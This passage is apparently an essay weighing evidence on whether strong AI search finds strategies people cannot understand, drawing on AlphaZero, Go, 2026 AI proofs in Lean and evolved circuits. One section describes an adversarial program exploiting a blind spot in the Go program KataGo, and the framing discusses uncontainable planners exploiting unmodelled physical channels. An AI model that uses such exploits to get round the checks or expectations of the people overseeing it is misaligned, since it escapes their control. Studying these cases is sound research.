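One chess opening also shows that a program's strong preference for a move may be weak evidence that the move is better. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies on the third move, which many experts now consider equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the resulting networks gave about 90 percent probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to the other. Someone who had seen only one of these networks might have thought its preferred reply was clearly better.

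For many years human players thought the Berlin defense, one of those replies, was slightly worse than the other. A program like AlphaZero could have corrected them sooner, but they would have learned to make more use of a method they already knew.

These comparisons cover openings, the most studied part of chess. AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas were more likely to appear later in the game.

### Teaching four grandmasters

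Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas in their grandmaster study, first released in 2023. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), explains their method.

When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives *v · z*, a measure of how strongly the concept is present. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for the simplest *v* that satisfied

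*v · z*(chosen line, step *t*) ≥ *v · z*(rejected line, step *t*) for every step *t*.

For some concepts the inequality was reversed, because AlphaZero chose the line of play to avoid something. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Two filters removed most of them:

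- **Teachability.** The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to improve its play more than training on ordinary AlphaZero positions did. The teachability stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining *v* from patterns of network activity in human games, and again from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed another 27 percent.

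Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 survived.

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

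| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal. Black pushed a pawn to drive the bishop away, and it retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour used an extra move, but it led Black to make a pawn push that weakened the shelter around the king. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept called the idea useful but "not natural."

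Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and the results support no more than that. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.12. But the results varied enough between concepts to imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is much less certain than reported.

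Some of the improvement may also have been unrelated to the concepts. The second set of puzzles could have been easier, or the first set could have prompted the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary AlphaZero positions would have helped rule out these explanations. The researchers made that comparison for the AI student but not for the humans.

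### How human Go changed

Go professionals provide a much larger test, because thousands of their games from before and after 2016 are on record. *Computers and chess masters* summarizes several studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions stayed fairly stable until a free program like AlphaGo appeared in 2017. Decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved most. Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared players doing military service in Korea, who had no access to such a program, with players who had access. Only the players with access improved significantly, which is good evidence that the programs caused the change.

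In 2023 Shin's group reported that after superhuman Go programs arrived, players who made more novel moves tended to make better ones. That fits the idea that the programs encouraged people to explore. However, researchers usually judge the quality of a move with a superhuman program, so a player can also score well by memorizing its moves.

Beheim later analyzed more than 118,000 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. He found a much bigger burst of new openings in the early twentieth century, when players had only each other to learn from. But his measure covers just the first two moves of each game, so it would miss most of AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences.

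*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "strategic tension" across whole games. Tension is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and depend on each other. In professional games, it peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed above its earlier level, close to that of games between strong programs. Higher-ranked players have lower tension in their games than lower-ranked players, so the rise does not simply mean that professionals got better.

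The rise began around 2008, though, eight years before AlphaGo's match. Cerioli and colleagues connect this to earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone, but professionals had little reason to copy programs far weaker than themselves, so something other than AI may have started the trend. Professionals also make more mistakes in the more complicated positions. Their error rates rise steadily as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. People can apparently adopt a program's style without executing it as well.

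### An attack that works on programs

The clearest example of a strategy that strong players would not have expected to work is an attack on KataGo, a freely available Go program that is stronger than any human. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo by having it play against a fixed copy and learn from the results. The program eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well.

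The attacker let KataGo surround a small group of its stones with a ring, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones, a mistake that a decent amateur would not make. Humans could learn the trick and use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program this way.

### Grading the cases

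The table sorts these cases by the four grades of novelty, as human players would have seen them when the strategies first appeared.

| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered | Known method | Professionals already played them |
| Move 37 | New combination | A standard kind of move on an unusual line |
| AlphaZero's queen sacrifice | New combination | Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen were both known ideas |
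| AlphaGo Zero's own corner sequences | New combination, or a new regularity in the weak sense | Anyone could follow the moves, but only play or search could show that they were better |
| The ring attack on KataGo | New regularity about one kind of opponent | It relied on a fault nobody had known about |

Players had often avoided the new combinations for a reason, and the same was true of some bets in poker. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held a few hundred dollars. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, but many now use them.

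Rules of thumb like these save people from examining every option, and they are usually right. A program that gets feedback easily can check the options they exclude. This supports the strong-optimization claim that unsearched parts of a strategy space can contain better strategies, even after centuries of study. It also suggests that people will understand many of these strategies once somebody points them out.

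People who understand a strategy may still refuse to use it. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, a program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus relied mainly on fleets when playing Germany, which left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thinks this opening could improve his average results. Dharna and colleagues report that he still won't play it in full, because he hates the thought of ruining a game he would otherwise have done well in.

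The attack on KataGo differs from the other cases. A Go expert who saw the plan beforehand would have expected any competent opponent to save the ring. She needed another fact about KataGo to make sense of the plan, so the attacker was strongly uncontainable in Yudkowsky's sense. Once she was told that fact, the plan was easy to understand. The attacker learned this fact by playing KataGo repeatedly, as the bottleneck view would predict.

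### Was any strategy closed to understanding?

People could understand all of these strategies, but the search for one beyond human understanding has been weak. The grandmaster study filtered ideas for teachability, which would have removed any such strategy before a human saw it.

Researchers also understand only part of what goes on inside these programs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* left most of the patterns it found in the network's later layers unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers, whose representations they call "alien."

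People may still be able to understand an AI's strategy even if the AI represents the game in a form unfamiliar to them. Most people cannot read the form in which a calculator stores numbers, but they can follow the sum. To show that a chess strategy was beyond human understanding, researchers would have to explain it to strong players as well as they could and find that the players still did not understand why it worked. Even then, the explanation might have been poor. The grandmasters had a few examples and limited time to study them, and they could not check how AlphaZero would respond to their own moves.

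### What the rules leave out

Board games cannot reveal new regularities of nature. Everything about Go follows from its rules, so AlphaGo Zero never had to measure anything outside the computer. No Go strategy could rely on an undiscovered physical law, as an air conditioner would have in the tenth century. Games are therefore good evidence that people leave valuable strategies undiscovered and that a stronger planner can find them, but they cannot show how often a real-world plan would depend on an unknown fact.

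AI systems can also practice board games unusually quickly and at little expense. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against a copy of itself. If a chemistry planner needed just one million trials, each lasting a day, and a laboratory could run 1,000 at once, the trials would take 1,000 days (about two years and nine months). The laboratory would also have to pay for the materials used in each trial.

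## Evidence from AI mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, as in chess, a program can check its work without interacting with the physical world. But mathematics is far larger than any board game, and people have been refining its methods for more than two thousand years. In 2026, AI systems proved several results that mathematicians had sought for decades. If powerful search leads to ideas outside human concepts, some of these proofs should contain them.

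To tell whether an AI proof goes beyond human concepts, one has to ask where its ideas came from and how long people took to understand them. Announcements are a poor guide to either. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed, so the methods in them were already known.

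### What a proof checker certifies

Some of the 2026 proofs are too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians rely on proof checkers, a practice called *formal verification*. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as Lean code, and a small part of Lean called the *kernel* tests each step against basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

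Mathematicians used Lean on hard proofs before AI systems wrote any. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Fields Medalist Peter Scholze asked specialists in formal verification to check one of his proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm it. The check took them half a year. Translating a single textbook page into code can take a person days or weeks, but AI systems now write the code themselves.

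Lean certifies only the statement as written. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), 3 − 5 gives 0, because no natural number is negative. Someone who forgets this convention can write a theorem about differences that does not mean what they intended, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. A file can also contain an unfinished step or an extra assumption, and a file that assumes a conjecture can prove it in one line.

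Software can list a proof's unfinished steps and assumptions, but a person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses and judge whether they express the intended problem. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, since a famous conjecture may take a few lines to state and millions to prove.

### Two problems from Erdős

In April 2026 an AI model solved an Erdős problem about *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Terence Tao observed that earlier workers on the problem had all started in the same standard way. The model instead started with a formula already known in related fields. Like AlphaGo's move 37, the proof departed from a habit that experts shared.

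In May, an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's *unit-distance conjecture*, which was about 80 years old. The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, so that for any fixed δ above zero, however small, it stays below n^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. The model's refutation used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers and fractions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the result as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

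Mathematicians already knew of a link between number theory and the geometry of the conjecture, but had not seen how useful it would be. Erdős's own arrangements were square grids, and counting equal distances in a grid comes down to counting the ways to write a number as the sum of two squares.

### The October release

People disagree about where the ideas behind one famous result came from. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that on the same day, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on closely related equations. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic working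 with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Until the dispute is resolved, the result is weak evidence about what an AI can find without people.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

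The most celebrated result is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The *Riemann hypothesis*, from 1859, is that all the zeros have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a margin next to real part 1 that narrowed as the imaginary part grew. One manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, however large its imaginary part. A second manuscript reaches the weaker limit of 11/12 by a different method. The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is that some fixed limit below 1 exists.

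Roberts's *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal." Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. But in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology calls the AI's proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." It relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered.

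By 22 October Dunn believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. According to *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026), people had edited the manuscript to make it easier to read, and OpenAI had departed from its standard procedure for the zeta work. Human editing therefore partly explains how quickly specialists followed the argument.

### A three-page proof after decades of failure

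The October release also contained a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be real numbers very close to 1 at which an *L-function*, a relative of the zeta function, equals zero. Numerical checks had made such zeros look unlikely, but nobody had been able to rule them out, although Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and many others had tried for decades.

Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* describes what followed. By 19 October Tao had published a sketch of the proof on his blog, where he praised a version by Ben Green of the University of Oxford as "particularly elegant." Green had worked it out in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and claims no human originality for it. Others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to simplify the proof further. By 5 November Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had a three-page version. The proof became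 shorter because he was trying to use more elementary classical tools.

This is perhaps the year's best evidence that people leave good strategies undiscovered, since specialists had missed a three-page proof in one of the most closely studied parts of number theory. It is also strong evidence that such strategies need not be beyond human understanding.

Mathematicians understood the proof quickly partly because AI systems could explain it to them. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version of the proof, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero saw only its moves, without explanations.

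### A hypothesis about the limits of computers

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. Imagine *n* switches and a list of rules, each mentioning at most three of them, such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off." Trying every setting to see whether one obeys all the rules takes up to 2^n attempts. There are faster methods, but according to ETH the running time of any method must grow like 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI's preprint claims a method whose running time is at most about

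2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log n divided by √(log n) shrinks toward zero, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(δn) for every fixed δ.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of the preprint's methods in terms that need only school algebra. If the switches fell into two teams and no rule mentioned switches from both, a computer could count the good settings of each team separately and multiply. Hard problems do not split like this. The method therefore alters the rules by an adjustable amount *T*:

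1. At *T* = 0 the problem is the original one.
2. At certain other values of *T* the problem splits into small teams that are almost independent, which makes the count much easier.
3. The count changes with *T* as a polynomial, so a computer can reconstruct the whole curve from what it finds at those values and read off the answer at *T* = 0.

Their example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on." Five of the eight settings obey both. The next step replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3, and the count becomes 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into two separate parts. The first two switches have three allowed settings and the third has one, which gives a count of 3. The count changes linearly with a slope of −2, so going back from *T* = 1 to *T* = 0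 adds 2 and gives the correct answer, 5.

Dias and Lima trace counting through polynomials to much earlier work, and the preprint also uses established tools such as error-correcting codes. On their account, the method looks like a new combination of existing techniques. They wrote their note in the same month as the announcement, which suggests that people can grasp the main ideas quickly. But they assumed the preprint's proofs were correct, and they only briefly explain the separate method that gives the preprint's best bound.

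The discovery has no practical use so far, and a planner scheduling flights would still use the old methods. If *C* were 1, the exponent would be about 0.74*n* for 1,000 switches and still 0.38*n* for as many switches as there are atoms in the observable universe. If *C* were 3, the bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10^126 switches. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that even improved versions of Anthropic's algorithm offer no gain on general problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

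The result matters more as evidence about the limits people place on a strategy space. Researchers never proved ETH, but hundreds of studies assumed it. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that most conclusions based on ETH survive with slightly different exponents if researchers go back to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. A limit that experts only assume is much weaker evidence against a strategy than a limit with a well-tested explanation, such as why chemistry can't turn lead into gold.

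Both companies published Lean versions of their proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, though still enough to refute ETH. Checking the formal statement is harder than for a theorem about prime numbers, because a claim about running time depends on how the code defines a computer and a single step.

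Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are helping to organize an independent review. Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, told the news agency AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Brunner and colleagues call the hypothesis false without waiting for the review, but the November paper *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it.

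### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the *generalized Riemann hypothesis*, which extends it to a family of L-functions. He published a four-page statement and more than 17 million lines of Lean code, but no proof written for people.

The next day the Mathlib Initiative and the nonprofit that develops Lean issued a joint certificate for the classical hypothesis. Mathlib, a shared library of formalized mathematics, contains its own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to that statement, so reviewers didn't have to trust his wording.

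HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes further checks by a reviewer named Sutherland, who compiled all 175,187 files. He found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and confirmed that it proved five stated theorems, including some about the generalized hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Individual reviewers therefore support the generalized result, but the joint certificate covers only the classical one.

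The certificate also affects the October results. If every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, then none has real part greater than 7/8, so the quasi-Riemann hypothesis for the zeta function is true even if OpenAI's own proof has a gap. The generalized Riemann hypothesis would likewise rule out Landau–Siegel zeros.

Alpöge traces the argument to a proof Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov worked with objects closer to polynomials, in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. His proof counts a repeated zero more than once. For example, (*x* − 1)² has a double zero at 1, which one can detect because its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so mathematicians could not simply copy the proof.

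Alpöge's replacement is a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. In a letter that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the work toward the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians, but he adds, "what else could it be?" The suggestion surprised him and then seemed natural, as new combinations often do.

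He also admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense." James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

### Length and strangeness

A proof can be too long to follow even if it contains no strange ideas. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any flat map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 configurations. A person could understand the method and why each check mattered, and could do some of the checks by hand, but doing them all would have been too tedious.

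By contrast, a proof with alien concepts might be short. Experts could verify its central step but could not connect the idea behind it to anything else they knew, even after a good explanation. They could not say why anyone would try that step, and they could not use the idea on a new problem. No reported proof from 2026 clearly fits this description.

At 50 lines to a page, the Riemann proof's 17 million lines of code would fill about 340,000 pages, but much of that length was unnecessary. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and judged it correct. That would fill about 1,500 pages, which a determined group could work through. Human mathematicians write very long proofs too. Alessandro Maria Masullo released a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, made without AI, which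 by his own account still has problems.

Breadth may be a greater obstacle to understanding. Alpöge says the argument uses an astounding amount of mathematics, some of it outside his own specialty. An argument that draws on five specialties can be too broad for any one reader to follow, even if each part is routine for someone. A team could work through the parts separately and then explain the whole.

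Shortening a proof is a fair test of whether its length made it hard to understand. If specialists can read the shorter version and use its method elsewhere, length was the problem. If they study a short version for years and still cannot explain why the central step works, that would be evidence that the proof uses ideas outside human concepts. The shorter Landau–Siegel proofs are easier to follow, but nobody has published a readable version of the Riemann proof.

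### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

Some critics think a result that nobody understands should not count as an achievement. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A reader can in principle work through a proof alone, so she does not have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true. The ideas in a proof also help mathematicians prove other things. Formal code can establish that a theorem is true without giving readers an argument they can follow or ideas they can use elsewhere.

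A certificate does leave out much of what mathematicians want. Impagliazzo told AFP that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind it, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution. More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that AI companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics.

But the objection is about the purpose of a proof, and a theorem can be true even if its proof is unpleasant to read. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that mathematicians already trust colleagues in areas they do not know. Scholze's proof was checked by computer for that reason. In the introduction to their article, De Toffoli and Duede go further and claim that AI proofs have given people no understanding, which the Landau–Siegel case contradicts. Their objection applies best to the Riemann proof as it stood in November, and it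 will be much weaker if somebody writes a readable version.

### New combinations or the first unreadable results

The table grades the main proofs by the ideas they use rather than by their results, since every new theorem is by definition a new result. The last column gives each proof's reported status up to early December 2026.

| Result | Grade of the proof | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive sets | New combination | Reported as solved |
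| Unit distances | New combination | Reported as disproved |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | New combination | Dunn believed one manuscript correct; specialist review was continuing in late October |
| No Landau–Siegel zeros | New combination | Several mathematicians have published shorter proofs |
| Refutation of ETH | Probably a new combination | Lean versions exist; independent review announced, no verdict reported |
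| Riemann hypothesis | Undecided | Joint certificate for statement and proof; no readable version |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Undecided | Claim with support from individual reviewers' computer checks |

One reading of this record is that AI systems are extremely good at combining ideas people already have. In the first five cases, the tools came largely from existing mathematics. Where reactions are clearly documented, experts could explain the main ideas within days or weeks. Even the Riemann proof builds on a proof more than fifty years old. The new proof's author expects others to simplify it enormously, "likely immediately."

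Alternatively, the Riemann proof may be the first of many results that people can check but cannot follow. Tao said in March that mathematicians prized the problem because they were fairly sure it would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between fields. Understanding AI reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas are new. People may also take longer to understand each result as the systems improve. Impagliazzo expects AI to take over most of the solving while humans verify and explain the results "until next year," when AI may do more of that work too.

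The first reading fits the evidence better so far, but the sample is biased toward it. OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results, or roughly one for every eleven problems. It probably solved the ones that needed only existing ideas, and some of the rest may need stranger ones. Reporters and mathematicians also write most about results they can explain. Nobody has publicly discussed hundreds of the October manuscripts, and some of those could be much harder to understand.

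The case for the second reading rests mainly on a single proof that was a few weeks old in the latest reports. Mathematicians took about a month to cut the Landau–Siegel proof to three pages, and the Riemann argument covers far more material. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, expects it to take time to understand. Before the institute considers an award, its rules require that at least two years pass and that mathematicians generally accept the proof. That is also a reasonable period for judging whether the proof's ideas are strange.

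### What mathematics leaves untested

These results do count against simple skepticism about systems that learned largely from human writing. Whatever reinforcement learning adds to a language model, such systems can now prove theorems that no human had managed to prove. The results also support Yudkowsky's claim that old knowledge can contain far more than experts have drawn from it.

But mathematics cannot refute the view that experiments are the bottleneck for planners, because proving a theorem doesn't require experiments. A planner trying to prove a theorem already has the axioms, and no missing measurement would change the answer. It can also test ideas quickly. One of the programs Sutherland used accepted the entire Riemann proof in about three minutes. Someone who holds the bottleneck view should therefore expect AI to advance fastest in mathematics, as it has.

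The heavy use of familiar tools also fits that view. Under Davidson's paradigm tax, systems trained on human writing should be best at techniques that people have written a lot about. Most of the ideas in the October proofs came from number theory, which has an enormous literature. A system with few papers to learn from might do much worse, even in mathematics.

After the Riemann announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test." A supporter of the bottleneck view could fully agree and still point out that testing a new drug takes far longer than checking a proof.

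Better mathematics could still help where physicists know the laws but cannot finish the calculation. The October release included a claimed faster way to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers), an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. Nobody has yet found a case in which it is faster on a real computer, but if it became practical, a planner could simulate more materials before making any.

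## Evidence from physical design and laboratory science

Machines and medicines have to work amid physical details that nobody has written down, whereas a proof depends only on its axioms. If powerful searches rely on facts that humans do not model, they should do so most often in physical design and laboratory science. How easily a search finds such facts depends on its feedback. Some searches have tested each candidate on real equipment within seconds, while others have used simulators of varying accuracy. In chemistry and biology, a single test may take weeks.

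### Searches that tested real hardware

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes an electronic circuit that a simple search designed directly on a chip. The circuit had to tell apart tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the cycles with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. The search could use only 100 of the chip's cells. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

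A string of 1,800 ones and zeros determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbors. Thompson used a *genetic algorithm*, a search that imitates natural selection:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings and loaded them onto the chip one at a time.
2. It fed ten half-second tones to each circuit and scored the difference between the circuit's average output for the two tones.
3. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining high-scoring strings and flipping a few bits.
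4. It repeated steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

The whole run took two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests, while there were roughly 10^542 possible strings. A search that tries so few possibilities needs a score that rewards small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, in which the score registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1, failed. So this problem did have the chain of improvements that the strong-optimization view requires, but the search could follow it only after a person had chosen a suitable score.

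None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages. Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without spoiling the circuit's behavior, and found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held their outputs constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

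The circuit had also adapted to the conditions of the experiment. It worked within the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, but another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

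Later measurements explained most of the circuit's behavior. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit settles into a fixed state. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, its output reflects how long the high period lasted. Some slow electrical effect must carry that information, perhaps charge building up in a stray capacitance, but engineers could not identify it. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced it. The engineers did work out how the rest of the circuit turns this effect into a steady output, and they found that the unconnected cells fine-tune the delays between signals.

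Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) reports an even stranger result. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats steadily, in this case 25,000 times a second. The search could connect ten transistors through programmable switches but had no capacitors. Random circuits hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search a starting point.

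Half of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator. But some high-scoring circuits didn't oscillate steadily. They had apparently picked up and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough to score well during the two-millisecond test. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Bird and Layzell discovered this when they viewed the output on an oscilloscope and saw a weak, rapidly changing signal. They also noticed that the output voltage of many of these circuits rose when a hand came near.

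Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

These are the clearest known cases of a search using a physical channel that its designers had not modeled. They fit Yudkowsky's claim that a planner in the real world has more options than its task suggests, and the searches were far less intelligent than any planner he has in mind. However, engineers in 2002 understood radio reception and stray capacitance well. The regularities behind the strategies were new to the engineers only because they lacked facts about one room and one chip, and a short explanation made the radio easy to understand.

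Both searches also found these channels by trial and error on real equipment, as the bottleneck view would predict. Bird and Layzell argue that a search run in simulation could hardly have found the radio, because the programmer must decide in advance which outside influences, such as radio waves, to include. That argument is weaker for a planner that writes its own simulations, since it could consider what else in the room might affect the circuit. But it would still have to measure which signals were present.

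### Designs from accurate simulators

In some fields, physicists can calculate almost exactly what a design will do, so a program can test millions of designs without building any. One is quantum optics, which studies individual particles of light, or photons. In 2016 Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna presented Melvin, a program that combined mirrors, crystals and other standard parts in many arrangements and calculated what each would do to photons. They wanted to *entangle* three photons in a complex way, so that measurements on them would be linked more strongly than classical physics allows. The team had failed to find a suitable arrangement, but Melvin found one, and physicists in Vienna later built it.

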